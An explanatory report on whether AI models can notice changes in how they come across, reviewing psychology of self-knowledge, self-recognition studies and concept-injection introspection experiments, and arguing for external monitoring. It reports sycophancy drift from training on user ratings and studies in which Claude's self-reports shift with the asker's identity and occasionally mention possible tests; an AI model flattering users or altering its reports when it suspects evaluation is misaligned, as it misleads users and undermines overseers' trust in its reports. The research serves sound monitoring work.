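# Whether AI models can notice changes in how they come across, and the case for external monitoring

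## What "presence" means and what noticing a change would require

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. A model's presence is how it comes across to the people who interact with it, including its tone, warmth, candour, attentiveness and consistency.

A model's presence can change when a developer releases a new version, when someone edits the model's instructions, or over the course of a long conversation. OpenAI counts five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year (Franzen, 2025, *OpenAI overrode concerns of expert testers to release sycophantic GPT-4o*). Researchers often call unintended change drift.

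The easiest way to find out about a change would be to ask the model, but that only works if the model can notice the change. If it can't, developers and users need external monitoring, which means measuring the model's behaviour, or people's reactions to it, without relying on what the model says about itself.

A model's presence, or how it comes across, differs from its capability, which is the range of tasks it can complete. Two versions of a model might solve the same share of a set of algebra problems while one corrects a student's mistake patiently and the other curtly. Presence doesn't imply consciousness, just as a letter from a bank can come across as cold without having feelings. Similarly, noticing a change means only that the model reports the change and would not have given that report if the change had not happened.

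Reception is what people feel, conclude and do after reading a model's outputs. A rater can score a transcript for warmth without meeting the user, but learning about reception requires studying the users, because the same warm reply may comfort one reader and strike another as fake.

Communication researchers already used the word "presence" in a different sense. Short, Williams and Christie introduced "social presence" in 1976 to explain how people deal with each other over telecommunication media. In *Social Presence*, Kreijns, Xu and Weidlich (2021) quote the 1976 definition, the "degree of salience of the other person in the interaction", and describe the original measure. Respondents rated a medium on four seven-point scales: unsociable to sociable, insensitive to sensitive, cold to warm, and impersonal to personal. Short, Williams and Christie regarded the result as a quality of the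 medium itself. Kreijns and colleagues object that the scales capture people's attitude to a medium and miss how real the other person seems. They also collect more than two dozen definitions from the literature, many of them inconsistent with each other.

*The Concept of Presence* (International Society for Presence Research, 2000) defines presence as a psychological state in which a person's perception overlooks, at some level, the part that technology plays in an experience. It states that presence is "not a property of a technology". One type, "medium as social actor", occurs when a person follows ordinary social norms with a computer that fills the role of a bank teller or a teacher. These definitions describe the user's sense of being with someone, whereas a model's presence concerns the manner of its replies. A user can find a chatbot cold and careless while remaining fully aware that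 it is software.

### Where a change can start

A language model consists mostly of weights, numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Large models have billions of them. The context is the text the model can read while it produces a reply, including instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and any stored notes. It usually includes a system prompt, a block of instructions that the company running the chatbot writes and the user normally doesn't see. As the model processes the context, it computes another set of numbers, called activations, which depend on that text. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next.

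Fine-tuning is further training that changes an existing model's weights. OpenAI describes its procedure, in a passage Franzen quotes, as having two stages. It first trains the model on examples of ideal responses written by people or other models. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it has the model answer prompts, rates the answers, and updates the model to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. A rating can reflect whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, or whether users like it, so the model can learn to give more pleasant replies without anyone writing an instruction to do so.

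A change in presence can begin in the weights, through fine-tuning or the release of a new model. It can also begin in the surrounding software and instructions. A company may rewrite the system prompt, add a feature that stores notes about each user, adjust the randomness of word choice, or send some requests to a different model under the same product name. A change can also begin in the conversation. Even when the weights and system prompt stay fixed, forty gloomy turns can make the replies gloomier, because those turns are part of the text that the model continues.

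### Four things a model might know

Suppose fine-tuning makes a model more flattering, so that it praises 60 out of 100 weak business plans instead of 20. The fine-tuned model might know at least four separate things about this change, and people who ask whether a model is "self-aware" about its manner tend to treat them as one.

A model might detect that something has altered its internal activity. Researchers test for this by adding a pattern to a running model's activations and asking the model whether anything seems unusual. If they add a pattern linked to praise and the model correctly reports an intrusion, it has detected one disturbance during one reply. That doesn't show whether it can tell how often it praises weak plans. Success in this test also wouldn't establish that a model can notice changes from fine-tuning, because after fine-tuning nobody is adding anything from outside,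 and the altered activity has become the model's normal activity.

A model might know its dispositions, which are tendencies that show up as rates over many situations, such as praising 60 of 100 weak plans. It could state its current rate accurately without knowing whether the rate had changed, since an earlier version might have praised 20, 60, or 90.

A model might know that it differs from an earlier version because someone pasted the release notes into its context. If the notes correctly describe the new version as more complimentary, the model can repeat that claim without any access to its own activations. The claim also doesn't specify how often the new version compliments users.

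The model might also know how people receive it. It could not work this out from the two rates alone, since extra praise could leave users encouraged, patronised or readier to put their savings into a bad plan. Reactions can also split, as they did over the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which pleased users who tried it before release but drew days of complaints afterwards. Knowing how people react would not tell the model the other three things either. If a user writes "stop fawning", the model has evidence that one person dislikes the reply, but the old version, with its 20 per cent rate, would sometimes have drawn that complaint too.

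A self-report is any statement a model makes about its own states, tendencies or changes. It counts as introspection only if it is caused by the state it describes, and not by general knowledge or by the model reading its own output. A model that repeats its release notes gives a correct self-report without introspecting. So does a model that rereads its last answer and calls it flattering, because anyone with the transcript could reach the same verdict. A model has privileged access if it has information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. For monitoring, a self-report without privileged access may be convenient, but it adds nothing that a careful reader of the same text could not have found.

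### A baseline, a current reading and a comparison

Noticing a change in a model requires a baseline (an earlier record or version), a current reading, and a comparison between them. In the same way, a thermometer reading of 19 degrees shows that a room has cooled only when someone compares it with an earlier, higher reading.

A baseline and a current reading are both hard to get for a change in disposition. The baseline has to cover many situations, and they have to resemble the ones in the current reading. If users mostly gave the old version good plans and the new version bad ones, the rates of praise would differ even if the model's disposition to praise hadn't changed.

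A single reply is also a poor current reading. If an observer knows both made-up rates, thinks the two versions equally likely, and sees one weak plan praised, the odds move to 3 to 1 in favour of the new version, because it is three times as likely to give praise (0.6 against 0.2). That still leaves a one-in-four chance that the old version wrote the reply. Praise for five unrelated weak plans in five separate conversations would move the odds to 3⁵, or 243 to 1. An observer who collects conversations can gather that evidence quickly, but a model that can read only the current conversation cannot, and it may also lack the baseline rate.

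How much evidence a model has of its earlier manner depends on what caused the change. When the conversation itself causes the drift, the earlier turns usually remain in the context for comparison, unless the software has cut or summarised them. After an edit to the system prompt, the model can read the new instruction but not the deleted one. After fine-tuning, the context may not contain any trace of the old version, and the new weights produce every answer, including the answer to "have you changed?". Any baseline would have to come from elsewhere, such as documents about the earlier version or traces left by the training itself.

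### How people do at the same task

Psychologists have put comparable questions to people, and the answers are less flattering than most of us would expect.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. When asked why they did something, people name a cause that seems plausible, and they are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. In one of their examples, a 1931 experiment, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they thought of making a pendulum. Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Some had first watched him twirl a weight on a cord, a cue Maier had found useless. All of them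 credited the useless cue and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

Psychologists still dispute how far the paper's general conclusion reaches, but another part of it is more useful for the question of change. Nisbett and Wilson distinguish awareness of an attitude from awareness that the attitude has changed, and they describe a 1973 study by Goethals and Reckman in which people had the first without the second. The experimenters recorded high school students' opinions on busing, the practice of transporting pupils between districts to integrate schools by race. A week or two later, they put like-minded students into a discussion with a confederate who argued the opposite case. Most of the students who had favoured busing came out against it. When asked to recall their original view, and warned that the experimenters would check, these students on average remembered having been against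 busing all along. No student reported that the discussion had changed his or her position. The students could report their current view correctly, but they no longer had an accurate memory of their earlier view to compare it with.

The closest human evidence on dispositions comes from the psychologist Simine Vazire. In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), she had 165 participants rate their own personalities and collected ratings of each from four friends and up to four strangers. She compared the ratings with the participants' behaviour in the laboratory, such as signs of nervousness during a speech to a stern examiner. Her essay for the National Humanities Center, *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), reports that people judged their own anxiety and self-esteem better than their friends did, and their talkativeness and assertiveness equally well. Friends were more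 accurate about intelligence and creativity, traits on which everyone would like to score well. The friends' ratings were too generous overall but ranked people in roughly the right order.

Warmth and candour are desirable and visible to other people, so they look more like the last group than the first. This is an extrapolation, because the study tested only two desirable traits, intelligence and creativity. But Vazire suggests something similar in Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010), saying that someone who feels warm and friendly but hears from family that it doesn't come across might pay more attention to their behaviour.

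Kenny and DePaulo (1993), in *Do People Know How Others View Them?*, reviewed eight studies of reception, with 569 participants in total. Each participant interacted with several others and guessed how those others saw them. This design separates knowing one's general reputation from knowing what a particular person thinks. On personality traits, guesses about the general impression correlated with the real one at .51 on average, where 1 would be perfect. For guesses about which individuals held an unusually high or low view, the average correlation was .13. Kenny and DePaulo conclude that people mostly base these guesses on how they see themselves rather than on the feedback they get. Socially anxious people, for example, expected to make a poor impression, and in the studies where this could be checked, others did judge them harshly. They could have been right without reading anyone's reactions,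 so an accurate statement about reception does not show that the speaker observed it.

The parallel with models is imperfect in several ways. A student who misremembers last week's opinion did hold it, whereas a newly released model version has no conversations of its own to remember. Vazire attributes people's blind spots partly to motive, since being clever or attractive matters a lot to them. A model's errors about itself may look similar but have another cause, such as the many human self-descriptions in its training text. Its errors may also lean in a different direction. An article from SPSP, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports that people tend to underestimate how positively others see them, but there is no particular reason to expect the same of a model trained on user approval. People also build up a general reputation over years of meeting others, while a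 chatbot has a huge number of conversations at once and, without some added memory, can read only one of them at a time.

An outside observer can test a model's earlier version on the same task as its current one, which is impossible with a person. For example, a developer who has kept the old weights can give both versions the same hundred business plans and count the differences in their responses.

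## What a model can observe of its own conduct and of how it is received

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should put her savings into a second café, and the model answers that the plan is bold and well thought out. The model can find out how she took that answer only from the text it receives afterwards.

### From the reply to the reaction

As the model writes, each word joins the context, so it can read the start of its answer while it produces the end. When the answer is complete, the computation stops until the software sends the model another request. The woman reading the answer may feel relieved, suspect flattery, or read it aloud to her sister. The company's logs may record when the answer went out and how long she took to respond, but not her expression or what her sister said. None of this enters the model's context, except the timing if the software adds timestamps.

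If she types a second message, the software sends the model the whole conversation again with the new message at the end. That message is ordinarily the model's only evidence of her reaction. "You're just telling me what I want to hear" is about as clear as such evidence gets. "Thanks, which permits do I need?" could come from someone the praise convinced or from someone who skipped it. If she instead rewrites her question to get a new answer, chat programs commonly drop the old exchange from the context. The model then sees neither the answer she rejected nor any sign that she rejected it.

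A user may press a thumbs-down button on a reply. The click goes to the company's database, and chat software doesn't normally pass it to the model. A developer could add the rating to the model's context, but the model still couldn't tell whether the user disliked the praise, the length or a factual mistake.

Suppose a user asks about opening a café and closes the window after one answer. The log would look the same whether she was satisfied, annoyed or called away. If she signs a lease because of the answer and the café fails a year later, probably no record will connect the two events unless she comes back to report it or a researcher follows up with her.

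### What happens to the ratings

A thumbs-down can affect the model months later, because developers collect ratings from many users and train on them, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Suppose a model praises half of all weak plans and criticises the other half, and users like 80 per cent of the praising answers and 60 per cent of the critical ones. Training on those ratings then raises the share of weak plans it praises to 70 per cent. The new weights produce praise at that rate, but they don't record the users' ratings or the old rate, and the model can't look up who complained or why.

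The model also could not tell from its new rate what had caused the change. The rate might have reached 70 per cent because users liked praise, because the company's staff wrote encouraging sample answers, or because the critical answers happened to contain more mistakes.

### Two versions, one prompt

Suppose the company gives the café question to its old model and its new one. The old model warns that rent would use up half the café's revenue, and the new model calls the idea bold. An engineer who reads both answers can see the difference. Neither model can, because each has only the question and its own answer in its context. Some chat products show a user two answers and ask which is better, but the user makes that comparison, and each answer is still generated without the other in context.

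A model can make the comparison when someone supplies a record. If a user pastes in an old transcript or a search tool fetches one, the model can read the earlier answer beside its own and is in much the same position as the engineer. But it may not know how the user or tool selected the transcripts. If the user saved only the conversations she enjoyed, the old version will look nicer than it was. Release notes help less because they describe changes that the developer intended or had noticed by the time of release, so they will often omit drift.

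Some products also keep memory files between conversations, mostly containing facts about the user. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues describe how this works in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in a 2026 study of how models treat recognisable users. Claude Code puts the e-mail address of the user's account into the context and keeps notes about the user that build up over time. A note could record that the user hates flattery, and a new model version could read it because the file outlasts the version that wrote it. But a note helps only if it reaches the context. In their sample memory file, a one-line entry gives the user's name and employer and points to a separate file, which Claude never opened in their experiments.

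Without any record, a model has to rely on its training text, most of which is older than the model itself. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, asked ten models which of them had written various texts. In one trial GPT-5, with its own name on the list of candidates, reasoned that OpenAI hadn't released gpt-5 yet, so the name couldn't be real. They also asked each model "Who are you?" ten times, and GLM-4.5, a Chinese model, claimed to be Claude half the time. A model that gets its own name wrong is unlikely to identify correctly how it differs from its predecessor.

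### Predicting a reaction and observing one

Models train on an enormous number of conversations, so a model may correctly predict that the café owner will enjoy the praise. That prediction rests entirely on text written before she reacted, whereas an observation would depend on her reaction. If two users had the same conversation and got the same answer, and one was pleased and the other offended, the model's prediction would be the same for both because it had the same text, but an observation would differ. The participants in the studies that Kenny and DePaulo reviewed had a similar limitation. They guessed their general reputation fairly well but could hardly tell what particular people thought of them.

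Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, tested something close to a model's ability to predict how a user will respond. A chat model receives a conversation as one stream of text, with markers showing where each speaker's turn begins, and it normally writes only the assistant's turns. The experimenters let each model answer a question, then added the marker that opens a user's turn and had the same model write that turn. They reasoned that if training has shaped a model to anticipate how people respond, the invented turn should refer to the answer, react to it or build on it. They call this capacity "interaction awareness". Another language model judged whether each turn was a genuine follow-up. Its agreement with human judges had a kappa of 0.726, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

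Shekkizhar and colleagues ran 11 openly available models on five sets of test questions in mathematics, science and instruction-following. When the models always chose the most likely next word, they rarely wrote genuine follow-ups. In the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 41.6 per cent for the smallest model to 96.8 per cent for the largest. Yet five of the family's eight models wrote no genuine follow-ups on GSM8K, and the other three wrote them for at most 1 per cent of the problems. Across the five sets, the Qwen models repeated the original question in 78.5 per cent of cases. OpenAI's gpt-oss models copied or paraphrased the assistant's answer in 70.2 per cent, and GLM-4.7 most often kept planning as if it were still the assistant.

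Models wrote follow-ups more often when their choice of words was more random. Qwen3.5-27B's rate rose from 0 to 22 per cent on GSM8K and from 1.5 to 35.9 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions on which gpt-oss-20b reached 47 per cent. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that the ability is latent in some models, meaning that a plausible user's reply is among the likely continuations but is not the most likely one. Cutting off the end of the assistant's answer also had a large effect on some models. GLM-4.7 wrote genuine follow-ups to 55 per cent of the mathematics problems instead of 1 per cent, for example by asking the assistant to finish, while Qwen3.5-27B stayed at zero.

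The team also fine-tuned the small Qwen3.5-2B on collaborative conversations, training only the assistant's side. Its follow-up rate rose from 1 or 2 per cent to between 46 and 48 per cent on two of the test sets, but its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.9 to 40.3 per cent. A variant trained by reinforcement learning kept its accuracy, but its follow-up rate reached only 9 to 10 per cent.

The near-zero rates are easy to overinterpret, because someone who has just received the right answer to a school problem often has nothing to add. When Shekkizhar and colleagues removed the last user turn from conversations about health and had Qwen3.5-2B write a replacement, it produced a genuine follow-up 36.7 per cent of the time, even before the extra training. The experiment also never instructs the model to imagine the user, so a model that fails might do well if asked how the reader would react.

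A high rate also would not show that a model predicts real people accurately, because a turn passes if it fits the conversation, whether or not any user would have written it. In one trial, the experimenters added "What do you think?" to the end of a poem by GLM-4.7. Writing as the user, the model replied with a sensible complaint that no real user had made: "The poem is great, but I requested at least 350 words."

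### Whether models recognise their own writing

Within a single conversation, the earlier turns are still in the context, so the model can compare how often it apologised early on with how often it does now. It can also notice that a user who used to write warm paragraphs has started answering in single words. The model needs only the transcript to observe these changes, but if gloomy turns have changed its manner, they may also affect its judgement. Researchers can also track such drift from outside, in the model's activations.

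The markers in a conversation show the model which turns are its own. Given a folder of unlabelled transcripts, it would have to recognise its own writing. Whether models can do this is "contested", according to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how models describe themselves.

Early results suggested that models can recognise some of their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, showed models two summaries of the same news article, one by the model itself and one by a person or another model, and asked which was its own. GPT-4 was right 73.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse, but both passed 90 per cent after fine-tuning on 500 examples. All three did worse when shown one summary at a time, and in that test GPT-4 labelled nearly every summary as not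 its own, including those it had written.

A model can pass a test of whether it recognises its own writing without recognising its own style. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) found that this small model relied partly on length, because its texts tended to be longer. When they trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model could still distinguish its writing from people's, but barely from other chat models'. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Davidson and colleagues, which found that models picked the answer they judged best, regardless of who had written it.

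Bai and colleagues report the worst result. They had ten models each write 100 short texts and 100 longer ones, then asked every model to pick the author of each text from a list of all ten. The models were correct about 10 per cent of the time, the same as guessing. At least 94 per cent of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, though those families had written only 40 per cent of the texts. In a simpler task, each model was asked whether it had written a given text, yes or no. Always answering no would have scored 90 per cent, but the models averaged 82 per cent on the short texts and 72 per cent on the long ones.

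Some of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and there they tended to attribute good writing to GPT, Claude and occasionally Gemini. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have deliberately trained commercial models not to recognise themselves, to avoid any appearance of self-consciousness.

Much of the disagreement may come from how the tests are designed. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested up to 21 models on many variations of the task. Accuracy depended on the kind of text, such as code or a summary, and on how the experimenters presented it. Models typically did better with two texts to compare than with one. They typically did worse when the text appeared as their own earlier turn than inside a user's message, although a model's own writing appears as its earlier turns in an ordinary conversation.

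In every format, models tended to identify whichever text seemed better as their own. They scored almost perfectly when the other text came from a much weaker model, but below chance when it came from a stronger one, because the better text was then the other model's. St. Amand and colleagues also asked models which of two texts was better. How often a model preferred its own text closely tracked how often it identified that text as its own.

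Quality doesn't fully explain the results, however. For the version with two texts inside a user's message, the researchers estimated how each model would do against an author of equal strength, as measured by people's votes in a public ranking. They estimated that 21 of 23 set-ups would score above chance, 17 of them clearly. They didn't control for length or correctness, so the sort of cue that Ackerman and Panickssery found may explain part of the remaining effect.

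A model that tends to identify the better text as its own may be worse at noticing a change in itself than one that merely guesses. If it were shown unlabelled answers from its old and new versions, it would identify the good ones as its own, whichever version had written them. In the closest case in these studies, Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could tell its summaries from GPT-3.5's, while GPT-3.5 struggled to tell its own from GPT-4's, which fits this expectation. But those two models were a generation apart, and none of these studies compared two versions of equal ability that differed only in warmth. Anyone who wants a model to compare old and new transcripts can avoid the problem by labelling them.

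Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs that models recognize their own text, without asking the models anything. They measured entropy, which is how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the possible next words. Entropy is the sum of −p log p over all the words, where p is each word's probability. It is 0 when the model is certain and about 0.69 when the probability is evenly split between two words. Five chat models processed their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts, and each had lower entropy on its own text than on any other model's. The gap was between 0.1 and 0.4 for models with around 70 billion weights and close to zero for those with around 2 billion. A version of Llama without chat training showed no gap. This gap doesn't count as noticing in the sense used here, because the model reports nothing and an outsider has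 to calculate the entropy.

In another experiment by Asvin G. and Lindsey, Llama-3.1-70B did report that someone had supplied part of its answer. They asked it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but they supplied the opening of its answer, "Haggis is". After the model finished the answer, they asked it whether someone had supplied the opening. In the five subject areas where it reliably detected short supplied openings, it gave "yes" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

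The researchers then replaced the numbers the model had stored while processing the question with those it would have stored if the question had been about haggis. The probability dropped below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements. The model's report therefore depended on an internal comparison of the answer with what the question had led the model to plan. This lets the model check its own conduct, but only within a single conversation. The check can reveal a sentence that the model did not choose, but after fine-tuning the new weights produce both the plan and the answer, so the two need not differ. The researchers tested only Llama-3.1-70B, which is well behind current models.

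### Answers that change with the asker

Before a user reacts, the context may reveal who they are, which can change what a model reports about itself. Zhong and colleagues assembled 280 user identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the American public. They presented these identities to Claude through Claude Code by changing the e-mail address, working folder name and memory entry, and kept the questions the same. When asked what it knew about the user, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled specific achievements for 61 to 71 per cent of the famous ones.

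Claude then did four tasks in which the user's identity should not have affected the answer, with about 100 items per task for each identity. In the first, it faced a dilemma, such as whether to give a food voucher to a starving person who wasn't on the approved list. It chose yes or no and stated how confident it was that it would really act that way. In the other tasks, it estimated its chance of solving very hard exam questions, graded answers from 1 to 10, and responded to borderline harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading task and Claude Sonnet 5 did the other three.

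Claude's stated confidence about its own actions was on average 1.4 percentage points lower with well-known AI figures than with ordinary users. Its estimate of its chances on the exam questions was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 lower out of 10. It also reasoned before answering the confidence question in 4 per cent more of the trials. The invented colleagues with the same employers produced smaller shifts in the same direction.

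These averages are small, but the effects vary widely between people. Claude's stated confidence fell by 5.0 points with Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, nearly eight standard deviations outside the range for ordinary users. Claude treated her borderline requests with suspicion 7.3 points less often than the average user's, and treated those of the linguist Emily Bender with suspicion 14 points more often. Zhong and colleagues stress that the effects are not evidence about the people themselves, and they think the behaviour is an accident of training.

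Claude's self-report changed depending on who asked. The person asking plays no part in the voucher dilemma, so an answer that reflected only Claude's disposition should have been the same for everyone. Zhong and colleagues didn't put Claude into the situations it was describing, so nobody knows which figure was more accurate. But anyone who compares self-reports from two versions needs to keep the asker the same. If an anonymous test account questions the old version and a famous researcher questions the new one, a drop of five points may come entirely from the change of interviewer.

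Claude's written reasoning showed little sign of this. Another model checked 14,066 trials and found that the reasoning mentioned who the user was in 118 (0.84 per cent) and a possible test in 213 (1.5 per cent). Anthropic releases only summaries of Sonnet's reasoning, so the full versions may have contained more such mentions. But written reasoning can't be the whole cause, because with reasoning switched off, confidence still dropped by between 1.1 and 1.3 points for the AI figures and by about 5 for Askell. Celebrities from outside AI made almost no difference in that run, so fame alone doesn't explain the effect.

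Zhong and colleagues then repeated the confidence and grading tasks on 24 models from six families, comparing Askell with two invented Anthropic employees and two ordinary users. Twenty-two of the models stated lower confidence to Askell than to the ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16 of them. No model stated significantly higher confidence to Askell. Older models mentioned the user more often in their reasoning traces, GLM-4.6 in 64 per cent of them and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30 per cent. The newest Claude and GPT models did so in under 3 per cent, although Gemini 3.5 Flash still did in 63 per cent.

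The people who cause the largest shifts also differ between models. When the team ran all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, in a simpler set-up without Claude Code, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest effect and Askell ranked 45th. A correction for one asker on one model would therefore not carry over to another model.

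## Whether models detect changes in their internal activity

A model might have privileged access to its own activations, which users and outside researchers usually can't see, but this is hard to test by asking. If a model says it feels unusually cheerful, nobody knows what the right answer would have been. Researchers get around this by causing the internal change themselves, with a method called concept injection.

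### How concept injection works

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which modifies the activations from the layer before. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic isolated a pattern of activations associated with bread. He gave a model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations just before the reply. He then subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread", which removed what the prompts had in common.

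Next, Lindsey added this pattern at one layer while the model processed a different text. The new activations were h + αv, where h is the normal activations, v is the pattern and α is the chosen strength. The text explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model, and asked whether the model detected one and what it was about. It didn't mention bread. In control trials he added nothing, since a model that always says yes would otherwise get a perfect score.

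An injected pattern also makes the model more likely to write about the concept, so the timing of its report matters. If the model writes "bread" and then says it must have been thinking about bread, it may have inferred that from its own sentence. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, said its mental state felt "like my typical amphitheaters", and only then remarked that this was odd.

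Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models he tested and both now more than a year old, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the most favourable injection strength and layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. With weaker injections, the models typically detected nothing. With much stronger ones, they produced garbled text or became inconsistent about their identity. None of the models Anthropic had released to the public claimed to detect an injected thought in 100 control trials, where nothing was injected. Injecting the same patterns during unrelated questions whose correct answer was no didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often.

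The model also did better when it was told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes in 42 per cent of 50 trials with an injection and 20 per cent of trials without one, and he judged that only two of the replies suggested introspection. A developer worried about drift would be closer to this situation, because nobody would know in advance what had changed.

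### Detecting an anomaly without identifying it

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large, openly available models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injected thought in 53.9 per cent of trials and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7 per cent, excluding garbled or off-topic replies. At the worst layers, both rates were around 4 per cent. Neither model falsely reported an injected thought in the control trials, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Zero out of 30 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of nearly 10 per cent.

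These higher rates are not directly comparable with Lindsey's 20 per cent, because his figure counted only trials in which the model also named the correct concept. Qwen did so in at most 13.9 per cent of trials at any layer, and Llama in at most 12.9 per cent. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 74.8 per cent of Qwen's specific wrong guesses and 21.3 per cent of Llama's.

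The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words, whatever the experimenters had injected. If the models could partly read the injected pattern, their mistakes should often have been near misses, such as "toast" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual but can't reliably identify it, so they make up a plausible answer. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people tend to name a plausible cause when they can't observe the real one.

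On this view, the model names the concept correctly because the injection pushes it towards the word. When the experimenters stopped injecting at the end of the question, Qwen detected the injection about as often as before but mentioned the concept much less often at the later layers. Correct guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones, after 15 to 43 words depending on the layer, compared with about 12. In another experiment, Lederman and Mahowald put the concept word into the model's own earlier turn. This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming at one layer from 6.1 to 23.8 per cent, but never raised its detection rate by more than 11.4 points.

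Some of the apparent detection may be a tendency to say yes. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had itself. Even under a strong injection at one of the better layers, in 29 per cent of trials it reported feeling as though it had hands, and in 16.3 per cent of coherent replies it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still think the detection is real at the better layers, because Qwen said yes more often when asked about its own injected thoughts.

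In smaller models, a tendency to say yes may fully explain the apparent detection of injected thoughts. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, tested Llama-3.1-8B with injections at 40 combinations of layer and strength. Injection made the model more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether it had detected an injected thought, but it had the same effect on questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" The correlation between the two effects was 0.999.

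Even where detection is real, it would be of limited use for monitoring how a model comes across if the model can't identify what changed. The model might report that something was off, but not whether it had become warmer or colder.

### Where the ability comes from

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the mechanism in Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google. They broke the model's internal activity down into features, recurring patterns that often correspond to a topic or a kind of phrase.

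Some of these features, which the team calls gates, push the model towards answering "no" when there is no injection. A much larger set, the evidence carriers, respond to injected patterns, and different carriers respond to different patterns. In the proposed mechanism, an injection activates evidence carriers in the layers just after it, and these suppress the gates in later layers. This weakens the default "no", so the model can report the injection.

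The team tested the gates by injecting a concept while holding gate activity at its level without the injection. Detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they instead copied the suppressed gate activity into runs without an injection, the model reported an injected thought in up to 25.1 per cent of those runs. Removing the top-ranked carriers reduced detection only modestly, which the team takes to mean that many carriers each contribute a little. Naming the concept relied mostly on other, later parts of the model, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's distinction.

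The ability appears during post-training, the stages that turn a model trained to predict text into an assistant. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injected thought in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there was one. The team then tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developer has published a version from each stage of training. After fine-tuning on sample answers, it still reported injections more often in trials without one than in trials with one. The next stage was direct preference optimisation, in which a model trains on pairs of answers and learns to favour the better one. After this stage, false reports almost disappeared, and the detection rate exceeded the false-report rate by 9.8 percentage points. The ability seems to depend on the comparison within each pair, because fine-tuning on the better answers alone didn't produce it.

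Post-training also affects how readily a model reports what it detects. When the team removed the activation pattern responsible for refusals, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and its false claims rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. In a separate experiment, they trained a fixed vector and added it to the model's activity on every run. This raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts not seen in training, without any false claims. They think the vector mainly makes the model more assertive in its reports rather than giving it a new ability. If a new version of a model reports disturbances more often than the old one, it may only have become more willing to say yes.

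### Training models to report injections

In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Rivera (2025) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights to report injections directly. Its accuracy rose from 0.4 to 85 per cent on concepts it had not trained on, and it made no false claims in 60 control trials. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) extended the work to seven models, training each on 500 concepts and testing it on 121 others. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5 per cent of injections and named the concept in 71.2 per cent of trials. Llama 3 8B detected 43.3 per cent of injections.

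The trained models could detect new concepts, but rarely detected patterns calculated by very different methods. Rivera and Africa measured how closely each new pattern matched the direction of the training patterns, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In Gemma 2 9B, detection rates were 64 to 96 per cent for methods that scored about 0.7 or more, and 9 per cent or less for methods that scored below 0.3. They conclude that the model had learned to recognise a family of directions rather than anomalies in general. The training may have encouraged this, since it included random noise that the models had to treat as no injection.

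The training also lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 82.8 to 13.0 per cent, though slightly weakening the added weights recovered part of the loss. Detection did not help the models resist being pushed into a wrong answer. In all five models tested, the trained version was easier to push than the original.

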